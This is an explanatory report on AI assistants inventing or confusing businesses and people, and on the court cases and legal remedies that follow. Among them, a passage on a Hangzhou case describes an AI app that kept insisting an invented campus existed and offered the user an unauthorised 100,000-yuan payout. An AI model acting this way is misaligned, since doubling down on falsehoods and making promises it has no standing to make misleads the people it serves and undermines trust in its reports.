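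The conditions were favorable, however. The researchers had supplied the tool with the correct measurements for every question except the first about the hard pair, so asking again usually fixed the error. A person who asks again about a fabricated dentist may instead get an invented phone number. The researchers also chose an error in which the model had low confidence, but models can produce nonexistent names with high confidence.

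Highlighting might also lead cautious readers to reject good information along with bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults search answers on public affairs and asked how much they trusted the answers. Highlighting reduced trust even when some of the text was green to mark high confidence.

Li and Aral found that reference links raised trust, and raised it just as much when the links were broken or invented. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, found that sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Both findings can be true. Li and Aral measured trust, whereas the studies in the review mostly measured what people went on to do. A link also helps a reader who opens it and finds that the page contradicts the answer, but it may reassure everyone else.

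The standard small-print warning has the least effect. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no detectable difference to whether medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Explanations can backfire because they make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people catch a system's errors in three different tasks. For local recommendations, the description might be a note that the assistant has not searched the web and often makes mistakes about individual doctors. The review describes no test of such a note.

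### Clicks outside the laboratory

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked a source in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. That gap may partly reflect differences in what people searched for, since Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of searches.

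A randomized experiment removes this doubt. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans and used a browser extension to hide the summaries from some of them for two weeks. On searches that would trigger a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, and people who couldn't clicked on 0.61. The summaries cut these clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's update. People whose summaries were hidden were no less satisfied with their searches.

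A person who doesn't click hasn't necessarily been misled. Someone who wants a phone number may get the right one from the summary and have no reason to go further. But a customer who never opens a pizzeria's website won't see that the advertised discount isn't there.

It is harder to find out how many people choose businesses this way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 60% read AI search summaries, about half use chatbots, and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. Searching for information includes getting help with homework as well as looking for a plumber. The estimate that 2% of ChatGPT conversations ask for a product or service doesn't answer the question either, because it counts conversations rather than people. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and asks it for a dentist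 once a year has chosen a business with AI, but adds very little to the 2%.

Better figures may come from Europe. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, a status that carries obligations to give researchers access to data.

### Who loses what

The table separates losses that researchers have measured from those that people have reported in individual cases and those that can only be inferred.

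| Who bears the loss | Measured | Reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Worse choices in experiments | Wasted trips, payments to fake shops, travelers stuck on a mountain after dark | Delayed medical care |
| Business wrongly described | – | Staff time, angry customers | Customers who stay away |
| Real business displaced by a false one | – | Shoppers paying a copy of a real store | Lost sales |
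| Business never named | Omission from answers, fewer website visits | – | Lost income |

A consumer's loss depends largely on when the error comes to light. A patient who phones a fabricated dentist finds out within minutes. Visitors to a fabricated hot spring find out after the drive, and a buyer who relied on a false cargo measurement may find out only after paying for the car. The car experiment is therefore a better guide to invented attributes than to fabricated businesses, which people often discover are fake when they try to use them. Delayed care is a worrying exception, because several dead phone numbers in a row could matter a great deal to someone with an urgent problem. The incidents and experiments described here don't include a measured case of such a delay.

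If an assistant falsely describes a business as closed, the business may lose customers without its owner noticing. To measure that loss, the owner would have to know how many people stayed away because of the answer.

Planted entities, such as cloned shops, probably cost real businesses more per misled customer than fabricated ones do. A cloned shop takes the customer's payment, and the real shop may lose the sale for good. A fabricated dentist can't treat anyone, so the patient still has to find a real one, and the practice that should have been on the list may get the appointment a day late.

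Businesses that assistants never name can lose out even if every recommendation is real. Audits have counted these omissions, but only simulations have estimated their effect on income. Agarwal and Sen measured an actual loss of clicks, and therefore of visits, but this mostly affects publishers that earn money from their pages. A restaurant loses nothing if a diner reads its correct address in the summary and turns up. Clicks on advertisements didn't fall in the experiment, so a business that depends on unpaid search results is at greater risk from the summaries than one that buys ads.

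### Why the people least able to check may receive the most inventions

A model answering from memory has the least information about places where little is written about local businesses, and that shortage also makes its answers hard to check. In a big city, a search that finds nothing is a good reason to doubt that a recommended plumber exists, but in a small town a real plumber might be just as hard to find online. A newcomer who doesn't know whom to ask is more likely to need the recommendation and less likely to recognize a false name.

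Some people are also less able to check AI answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. Li and Aral found that reference links, valid or not, raised trust more among people without a college degree. Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks more among older users.

In Li and Aral's study, however, people with a college degree trusted AI answers more to begin with. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, so fewer of them are exposed to fabrications. Familiarity with a subject isn't a reliable defense, since study participants who felt they knew the topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer.

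None of these studies measured both how many false names people received and how well they could check them, so it is an inference that people who receive more false names are also less able to check them. The inference is strongest for people using an assistant without search. Ibrahim and Zaki found little difference between large and small cities in the match rate for doctors when search was on.

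### Getting an error corrected

A business owner's options depend on the source of the error. If the assistant read an outdated page, the owner can correct the business's website and Google listing, and ask directories to correct their entries. An assistant that searches the web may then pick up the change without retraining. If the source is a fake shop's site, the owner can report it to the search engine and ask the hosting company to take it down.

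An error from the model's memory is harder to correct, because there is no entry to edit. The developer can block the statement, retrain the model or make it search the web. The business owner can only report the answer, for example with the feedback buttons in ChatGPT and AI Overviews, and publish the correct information where a search will find it. When the system has confused two businesses with the same name, both businesses' web pages may already be accurate. Giving the full address on every page might help the software tell them apart, but this is a guess.

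Corrections sometimes work. Gemini falsely reported that Esin, in California, had closed, and the owner got the report corrected. The false claim about a hot-dog-eating journalist faded from AI answers after it made international news. These cases don't show how long an ordinary business would wait for a correction, or how often its request would fail.

An owner also can't confirm a correction by asking once, because answers vary. If an assistant still falsely says the business has closed in one answer out of five, five checks would all miss the error 33% of the time, and it would take 14 checks to bring that chance below 5%. Checks are more reliable when made in the app customers use and from their location, since both can change the answer.

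A fabricated business has no owner to run these checks, so unless the developer audits the names, a correction depends on a misled customer reporting the error.

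## Court decisions on false statements about businesses and people

The owner of a real business can sue if an AI assistant's developer won't correct a false answer about the business. Courts in Germany and the United States have ruled in several such cases, with conflicting results. The results conflict partly because the laws differ and partly because the cases have reached different stages.

### What a court has to decide

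Suppose an assistant falsely tells people that a patient has sued the Alder Street Clinic for malpractice. If the clinic sues the developer, the court has to decide whether the answer states a fact. The claim that a lawsuit exists can be proved true or false, whereas "the staff are unfriendly" is closer to an opinion, which the law protects more strongly.

The court must also decide whose statement it is. A newspaper is usually legally responsible for an accusation it prints, but a search engine that links to the article usually isn't, at least until somebody complains.

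The required degree of fault depends on the country and the plaintiff. In the United States, a private person or business normally has to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding any fault, but it normally has to find fault to award damages.

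To win damages, the clinic generally needs to show what it lost because of the answer, although US law presumes harm in some cases. A statute may also make the developer immune, even if the clinic is right about everything else.

### Two Munich publishers and someone else's scam

A regional court in Munich issued the most detailed ruling on who is making the statement in an AI answer when it decided case 26 O 869/26 on May 28, 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The plaintiffs were a publishing house that has 12 imprints and runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

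When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". On January 20, 2026, a search for the name with that word produced an AI Overview that began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, customers ended up in paid subscriptions without realizing it, and the company often changed its name to be harder to identify. The names listed in the overview included those of two unrelated companies. The overview also advised readers not to pay unjustified bills and to be extremely careful.

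A second search six days later gave a different text, which LG München I also reproduced. It presented one of the unrelated companies as another name for the shop and added a story about "Premium Gold" packages billed after phone calls. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was real but did not mention the publishers, and attached its accusations to the wrong business. In the same kind of mix-up, a bakery in Ontario was given the closing date of a bakery with the same name in Illinois.

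The publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter on February 2 and also emailed it. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, so the publishers submitted the complaint again. A search on February 10 still returned a similar text. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

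German law distinguishes between those who directly cause an infringement and those who only contribute to it. As Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, courts had treated search engines as contributors, which were liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. Google argued that AI Overviews should be treated the same way because they displayed information from other websites.

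The Munich court disagreed because the overview answered the question with a "yes", arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice, none of which appeared in that form on the linked pages. Above all, the overview connected the publishers with companies that no linked page connected them with. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms.

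Google relied on two decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court declined to make search engines check every page they link to, because the internet would be practically unusable without search engines and they have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich court replied that people can use the internet well without AI Overviews, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The other decision, from 2013, concerned autocomplete, and the Munich court considered suggesting a search term different from composing an answer to the search.

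Google's lawyers also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Research on reliance supports the court's view of how people read, since few open the sources of an AI summary.

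The hosting protection in the EU's Digital Services Act did not protect Google either, because it covers information that a company stores for others, and the court had found that the overview was Google's own content. The judges also noted that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. They reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some checking to disprove.

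Lawyers disagree about what the ruling requires before anyone complains. TCI Law, in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, reads it as ending the rule that a company has to act only after a notice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds no general duty to monitor overviews and puts more weight on what Google must do after a complaint. The judgment partly supports both readings. The court denied Google the notice-based protection that search engines have, but also said that one might consider requiring checks only after a notice. It did not have to decide this because the publishers had sent one.

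### What Google has to stop saying

The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, including the alleged links to the other companies, the subscription traps and the refusal to unlock paid content. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000, and the order also applies outside Germany. The publishers did not ask for damages in this proceeding.

The statement that the shop was "known for" dubious practices counted as an opinion because it mixed fact and judgment. German law usually protects even unfair opinions, but this one lost its protection because it relied on the false claim that the shop was connected with the other companies. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

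Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true. It submitted customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court held that anonymous reviews did not show the claims were true, and that none of the reviews described people subscribing without knowing it. A business with some bad reviews can therefore still object when an overview turns those reviews into an accusation of fraud.

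The publishers lost on two statements. The court did not consider the first, that they worked with a debt collector, damaging enough to make Google prove it. It said that neither overview contained the second, that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, although the first overview ends with almost exactly those words. Grammatically, the words describe "a known scheme" and not the company, which may be how the judges read them.

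By the hearing, Google had pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared. Newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court granted the order anyway because Google had not signed a binding promise and could not rule out that the text would return.

Google called the case one of "specific and narrow errors" and said it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google had a month to appeal, and TCI Law says it is not known whether it did. The order is a preliminary injunction, which under German procedure cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court could give a final ruling only in a full lawsuit. Vetrugno expects that ruling to come in a different case, from Hamm, where the appeals court found a similar responsibility under unfair-competition law and allowed a further appeal.

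### A different view in Berlin

Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court described the same Google feature differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named cheaper imitations of its brands. The court refused to order Google to stop. It held that an ordinary user sees the answers as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also said that Google had no decisive influence over their content.

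SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two rulings are compatible. The Berlin answers mostly kept to what their sources said, while the Munich overviews added claims that weren't in theirs. The legal questions also differed, because trademark liability depends on whether a company uses a brand in its own advertising, and Google doesn't sell perfume.

This explains why one plaintiff won and the other lost, but the courts still disagree about whether Google controls the text. The Munich court attributed the text to Google because Google influences the algorithms, while the Berlin court declined to because the content depends on what other people have published. Both descriptions are partly true of an assistant that searches the web. The Munich decision is more relevant to a business owner fighting a false accusation, since nobody in the Berlin case complained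 that the AI had invented anything about the perfumes.

Other German cases show that winning also depends on proving the answer false. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could in principle be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The leading American decision favored the developer, OpenAI. On May 3, 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the foundation was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding it and embezzling its money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, sued OpenAI in Georgia.

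On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three reasons for the ruling, each of which would have been enough on its own.

The answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he supplied and had no information about the period when the suit was filed. Riehl also had experience with ChatGPT's errors and knew about the real lawsuit. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that he established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

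As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence of it. The court found that he had not shown negligence either. The negligence finding matters more to a local business, which would usually have to prove only negligence. Gibson Dunn, the firm that defended OpenAI, says it succeeded by arguing that OpenAI leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and works hard to warn users about them. If other courts accept that argument, a careful developer could owe a plumber nothing for a damaging mistake, at least until the plumber reports it.

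The remaining reason was that Walters could not recover damages. Riehl had not believed the accusation, so it is hard to see what Walters could have lost.

A person looking for a plumber is much less able than Riehl to check an answer, because they probably don't know the business and may have no court file to compare it with. The ruling's reasoning about a reasonable reader may therefore not apply to a customer who reads a false accusation in a search summary. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind judges in other states.

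Warnings helped OpenAI win in Georgia, while the Munich court found no indication in Google's AI Overviews that they might be unreliable. TCI Law notes that the overviews now end with a small gray line saying that AI responses may include mistakes, and suggests that a prominent warning at the top might help Google in court. Such a warning might not help readers much, since ChatGPT's small-print warning made no detectable difference to the medical students mentioned earlier.

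### Wolf River Electric v. Google

The American case closest to the Munich one involves Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Google's AI Overview allegedly named it as a defendant in a lawsuit that the state's attorney general had brought against several other solar companies, according to Mealey's in *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). The complaint says that none of the pages Google cited reported such a suit against Wolf River, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. Four of the company's officers are also suing, because some overviews named them.

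Wolf River served its complaint on March 14, 2025, with a letter claiming that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024 because of Google's statements. Google moved the case to federal court. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had moved it too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) and sent it back to state court. The letter mattered because federal courts hear such cases only when enough money is at stake, currently more than $75,000, and Google could see from the letter in March that the claim was far larger.

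The court did not decide whether the overview was defamatory or whether Wolf River lost $24.7 million. To recover that sum, the company would have to connect lost contracts with the false answer, using evidence such as a customer's remark that "I read that the state is suing you." There is no such evidence when a customer chooses another installer without saying why.

Google said that it had acted quickly to fix the problem, but a search for complaints about Wolf River still produced the false claim on November 11, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have a better argument about fault than Walters had, because it is harder for a developer to say that it didn't foresee one false sentence among billions when it received a lawsuit about that sentence eight months earlier.

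### Starbuck v. Google

On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over answers from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the chatbot allegedly made false accusations of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him.

Google had filed a motion to dismiss, which requires the judge to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide whether they could support a claim. Judge Meghan Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. She did not find that Bard had defamed Starbuck.

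Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence, which shows how little an allegation needs to survive this stage. The chatbot's statement is very weak evidence, because a language model can produce a false account of its own programming just as it can produce a false criminal record.

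Walters's case is a reason not to read too much into Starbuck's success. Walters's suit also survived a motion to dismiss, on January 11, 2024, according to a brief filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* points out that the judge gave no explanation for letting the suit continue. Walters lost 16 months later. The table shows how far each case had gone by its latest ruling described here.

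| Case | Latest ruling | Did the court decide on liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers v. Google | Preliminary injunction, May 2026 | Yes, provisionally against Google |
| Perfume company v. Google (Berlin) | Injunction refused, June 2026 | Yes, for Google on trademark and competition law |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Judgment without trial, May 2025 | Yes, for OpenAI |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Return to state court, January 2026 | No |
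| Starbuck v. Google | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | No |

None of these American rulings has held an AI company liable for a false answer.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may be another obstacle for American plaintiffs. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider," so a person defamed in an online review can usually sue the reviewer but not the website. The Walters decision rested on other grounds, and neither the Wolf River order nor the early ruling in Starbuck's case settled how Section 230 applies to AI answers.

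The argument against immunity is that an assistant writes new sentences, and the law's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If no website ever said that the state had sued Wolf River, it is difficult to name another provider who supplied that claim. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said that they don't think it covers such output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, although his remark was not a ruling.

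Defenders of immunity reply that a model only rearranges other people's information, as search engines have always done. They can cite some precedents. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result had placed a man's name directly after words from an unrelated case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because the words came from someone else's page and Google had only shortened them automatically. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), real locksmiths complained that search engines displayed fake local competitors. Another appeals court ruled for the search engines, even where they had turned the scammers' location claims into pins on a map.

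There is also a practical argument for immunity, because nobody can check in advance every sentence a model generates about millions of businesses. Without immunity, the cost of lawsuits might keep smaller developers out of the market or lead them to block useful answers.

The strength of each side's case probably depends on the type of error. If an assistant accurately repeats a fake locksmith's website, the false information came from the scammer, and *Marshall's Locksmith* is a close precedent. If the assistant invents a malpractice suit from memory, immunity is much harder to justify, because no other provider made the accusation. Mixing up two businesses falls between these two cases. In *O'Kroley*, the misleading text combined words already on the page, whereas an AI Overview may state outright that the two businesses are the same.

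Immunity for developers would also do the most harm when the AI invents the accusation, because the business would have nobody to sue. This worried the Munich judges. A business defamed by a review can at least try to sue the reviewer.

### The complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

People in Europe can also complain to a data-protection authority without going to court. When the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of such a crime. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children.

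In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data-protection authority. The complaint cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and to fine the company. ChatGPT had by then started searching the web when asked about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

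This route avoids some of the problems that defeated Walters, because Holmen doesn't have to show that anyone else read and believed the answer, or that he lost money. It is less clear what correcting the data would mean, because a model has no file on Holmen to edit. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not itself store personal data, even if its answers contain some. Later that year, the EU's data-protection board said that regulators have to decide this for each model individually. Under Hamburg's view, a regulator could act against the false answer but would find it harder to demand changes to the model.

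Companies can't use the GDPR in this way. LG München I held that it did not apply to the two publishers because it protects only natural persons (human beings). A dentist could therefore complain under the GDPR about a false statement that she had lost her license, but a company that owns a dental practice could not do so about a false statement that the practice had closed. A plumber who trades under their own name without forming a company is probably covered.

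### Errors that give nobody a claim

Many invented attributes harm a business without damaging its reputation. A false report that a restaurant has closed, for example, doesn't accuse the owner of anything. American law has a separate claim for such statements, injurious falsehood, but the owner generally has to prove a financial loss and show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that risk. Stefanina's pizzeria would find this hard to prove over its invented discounts, and a restaurant falsely reported as closed would find it even harder. If the error continued after a documented complaint to the developer, the complaint would help to show knowledge.

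Nobody can sue on behalf of an entirely fabricated business or person. The Munich publishers could sue because the overview named them and readers could recognize them. If an assistant recommends a nonexistent Dr. Elinor Vance, a real doctor with the same name might have a claim if the answer said something damaging that readers would take to be about her. Calling her "one of the best family doctors in Denver" isn't damaging.

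The real doctor who should have been on the list isn't named either, so she can't sue for defamation. LG Berlin II rejected the perfume company's claim under unfair-competition law because Google and a perfume seller do not compete with each other. A court would probably reject a similar claim by a Berlin dentist who lost a patient to an invented colleague, for the same reason.

An invented business or person cannot sue, so the lawsuits concern false statements about real ones. The number of lawsuits therefore doesn't indicate how often assistants invent businesses. Sanctions on lawyers are an exception, because a judge can punish a lawyer for citing a fabricated case without anyone having to sue over it.

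### Will assistants stop naming small businesses?

Some lawyers worry that stricter liability will make AI less useful. Grünecker warns that attributing every answer to the provider would encourage excessive moderation. TCI Law says Google's safest course would be to have its AI say nothing negative about any company or person. Someone who asks whether a suspicious email is a scam would then get no useful answer.

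The argument could also apply to recommendations. A developer earns very little from naming a particular plumber, and a single lawsuit could cost far more. Software has fewer pages to check an answer against when a business is small, so a cautious developer might leave small businesses out and recommend only national chains.

That would be a serious drawback, but the cases described here give developers little reason to do it. All the plaintiffs who complained of false statements objected to accusations, not recommendations. A developer can remove an unsupported claim that a plumber is a fraud and still give the plumber's name and phone number. Google's later overviews about the Munich publisher similarly warned readers not to confuse it with the dubious company. Liability for false details could help small businesses if it led developers to check answers against their sources more carefully.

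The worry about warnings is more convincing, because a warning is an accusation. Assistants in Podqi's test rarely warned shoppers about risky shops. If developers fear lawsuits from those shops, warnings could become even rarer, which would benefit fake shops. A rule that requires action only after a complaint would reduce the pressure on developers, but scammers can also send complaints, so someone would have to check them.

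Developers may also become more careful about businesses that can afford lawyers than about those that can't. The Munich publishers had the means to collect screenshots, send formal notices and go to court within months. A family bakery has the same right to object, but a developer has less reason to expect a lawsuit from it.

None of the audits has compared assistants' answers before and after a court ruling, so the effect on small businesses remains a prediction. Assistants already left out most of the venues in the Bali audit without any legal pressure.

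## Liability to consumers who relied on a false recommendation

A traveler who drove to a hot spring that doesn't exist can try to recover the wasted money, but not by suing for defamation, because the false answer was not about the traveler. The chance of success depends largely on whose AI gave the answer. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website is informing its own customers about its own fares, whereas OpenAI and Google offer general assistants, often free of charge, that answer questions about millions of businesses the two companies have no dealings with. So far, claimants in Canada and Germany have won against businesses over chatbots on the businesses' own websites, while a user in China has lost against the developer of a general assistant.

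### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced fare for bereaved relatives after traveling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the reduced fare on November 17, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

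Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims body in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to prove five things:

- The company owed the claimant a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.
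- The claimant suffered a loss as a result.

Rivers held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care because of the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline. Customers had no reason to think that one part of the website was more reliable than another, and Rivers did not think they should have to check one against the other.

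Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference between the two fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The prices listed in the decision differ by C$670.88, so two arithmetic errors cost Moffatt C$20.

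Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but it carries little formal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. In a 2024 piece titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law professor Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

The case also left open whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada. The airline referred to its contract terms but never submitted them, so Rivers held only that it had not proved a contractual defense. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, so it may have been a scripted program with an error in its script. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless presents the case as one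 about AI hallucination.

### A German clinic's invented specialists

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, issued a more authoritative ruling on May 12, 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers Botox and laser treatments, had a chatbot on its website that described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. According to the judgment, the website had advertised specialist titles for some current or former employees but never for the directors. The chatbot may have attached an employee's title to the wrong doctor.

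Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that the court treated the answers as misleading commercial acts by Aesthetify itself. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and held that the company would be responsible even if the chatbot had learned only from accurate data. Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off but had not signed a binding promise to stop making the claim, so the court ordered it to stop. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

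DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The cases were decided under different rules, however. Rivers had to find that Air Canada had been careless before awarding Moffatt money. The Hamm court did not need to find carelessness, but its order compensated nobody, so a patient who had paid for treatment because of the false title would need a separate claim.

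### The campus in Hangzhou

The closest case to a false recommendation by a general assistant comes from China. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked an AI app about a university. Sixth Tone reports that the app invented a campus and repeatedly said it existed. When Liang presented evidence that it didn't, the app told him it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The lawyer Ivy Liang, who shares the plaintiff's surname, instead describes the original error as a wrong address, which would make it an invented attribute rather than a fabricated campus.

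The court dismissed Liang's claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It treated the AI's answer as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered concrete damage, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that Liang had shown no such damage and that nobody had authorized the AI to make binding promises.

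Both Rivers and the Hangzhou court rejected the idea that a chatbot could be legally responsible for its own statements. Air Canada lost a defense as a result, whereas Liang could not enforce the promise he was relying on. The law of agency offers one way to reconcile the results. A company can be bound by a representative's promise if it gave the customer good reason to think that the representative was authorized to make it. An airline gives customers such a reason when it puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds, but they have much less reason to think that a developer has authorized its assistant to offer strangers 100,000 yuan.

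### A traveler looking for a hot spring

Suppose a general assistant recommends a hot spring with a heated hut at the end of a mountain road, and neither exists. A traveler pays a driver $160 to get there, about what the two tourists in Peru reportedly spent looking for a canyon. If the driver then leaves, the traveler might also get frostbite during a night without shelter. Different liability rules often apply to the financial loss and the physical injury.

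A claim under the contract with the developer is weak. Terms of use for AI assistants typically warn that answers may be wrong, tell users to check them, and limit what the developer has to pay. European and British courts can strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts, particularly those that exclude liability for injury. But striking out a term only removes a defense, and the traveler still has to show that the developer broke a promise or breached some other duty.

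Disclaimers also matter outside contract law because they affect whether it was reasonable to rely on an assistant's answer. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters's defamation suit, even though small-print warnings seem to have little effect on what users do.

For negligence, the traveler can easily prove two of the five points in Moffatt's case, the false statement and the loss. The duty of care is harder to prove because the traveler bought no trip from the developer, whereas Moffatt was Air Canada's customer. Courts in common-law countries are also cautious about making people pay for purely financial losses caused by careless statements, partly because one mistake can reach an unlimited number of people. They allow claims for physical injury more readily, so the traveler would have a stronger claim for the frostbite than for the fare.

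The traveler would also have to show that the developer was careless. The best argument is probably that the assistant answered from memory when it could have searched the web, since search greatly reduces some errors of this kind. The developer would reply that the traveler could have looked at a map before hiring a driver.

### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law often applies whether or not the trader was careless. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from giving false information that is likely to lead an average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. In 2015, in a case about a Hungarian cable company, the EU's Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer can break this rule, even if the mistake was unintentional and the customer could have found the right information elsewhere. EU countries must also give consumers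 harmed by such practices access to remedies, including compensation.

The traveler would struggle to rely on the directive because it covers conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. The developer supplies an assistant and does not sell visits to the hot spring. Its position would be weaker if it earned a commission on the trip or sold advertising beside the answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and that the ads are most likely to appear with requests for product recommendations.

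In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC could act against a developer that exaggerated its assistant's accuracy. Consumers can't sue under the Act, so a consumer who relied on a false recommendation would have to use state consumer laws. Many of these laws allow private lawsuits, but their requirements differ.

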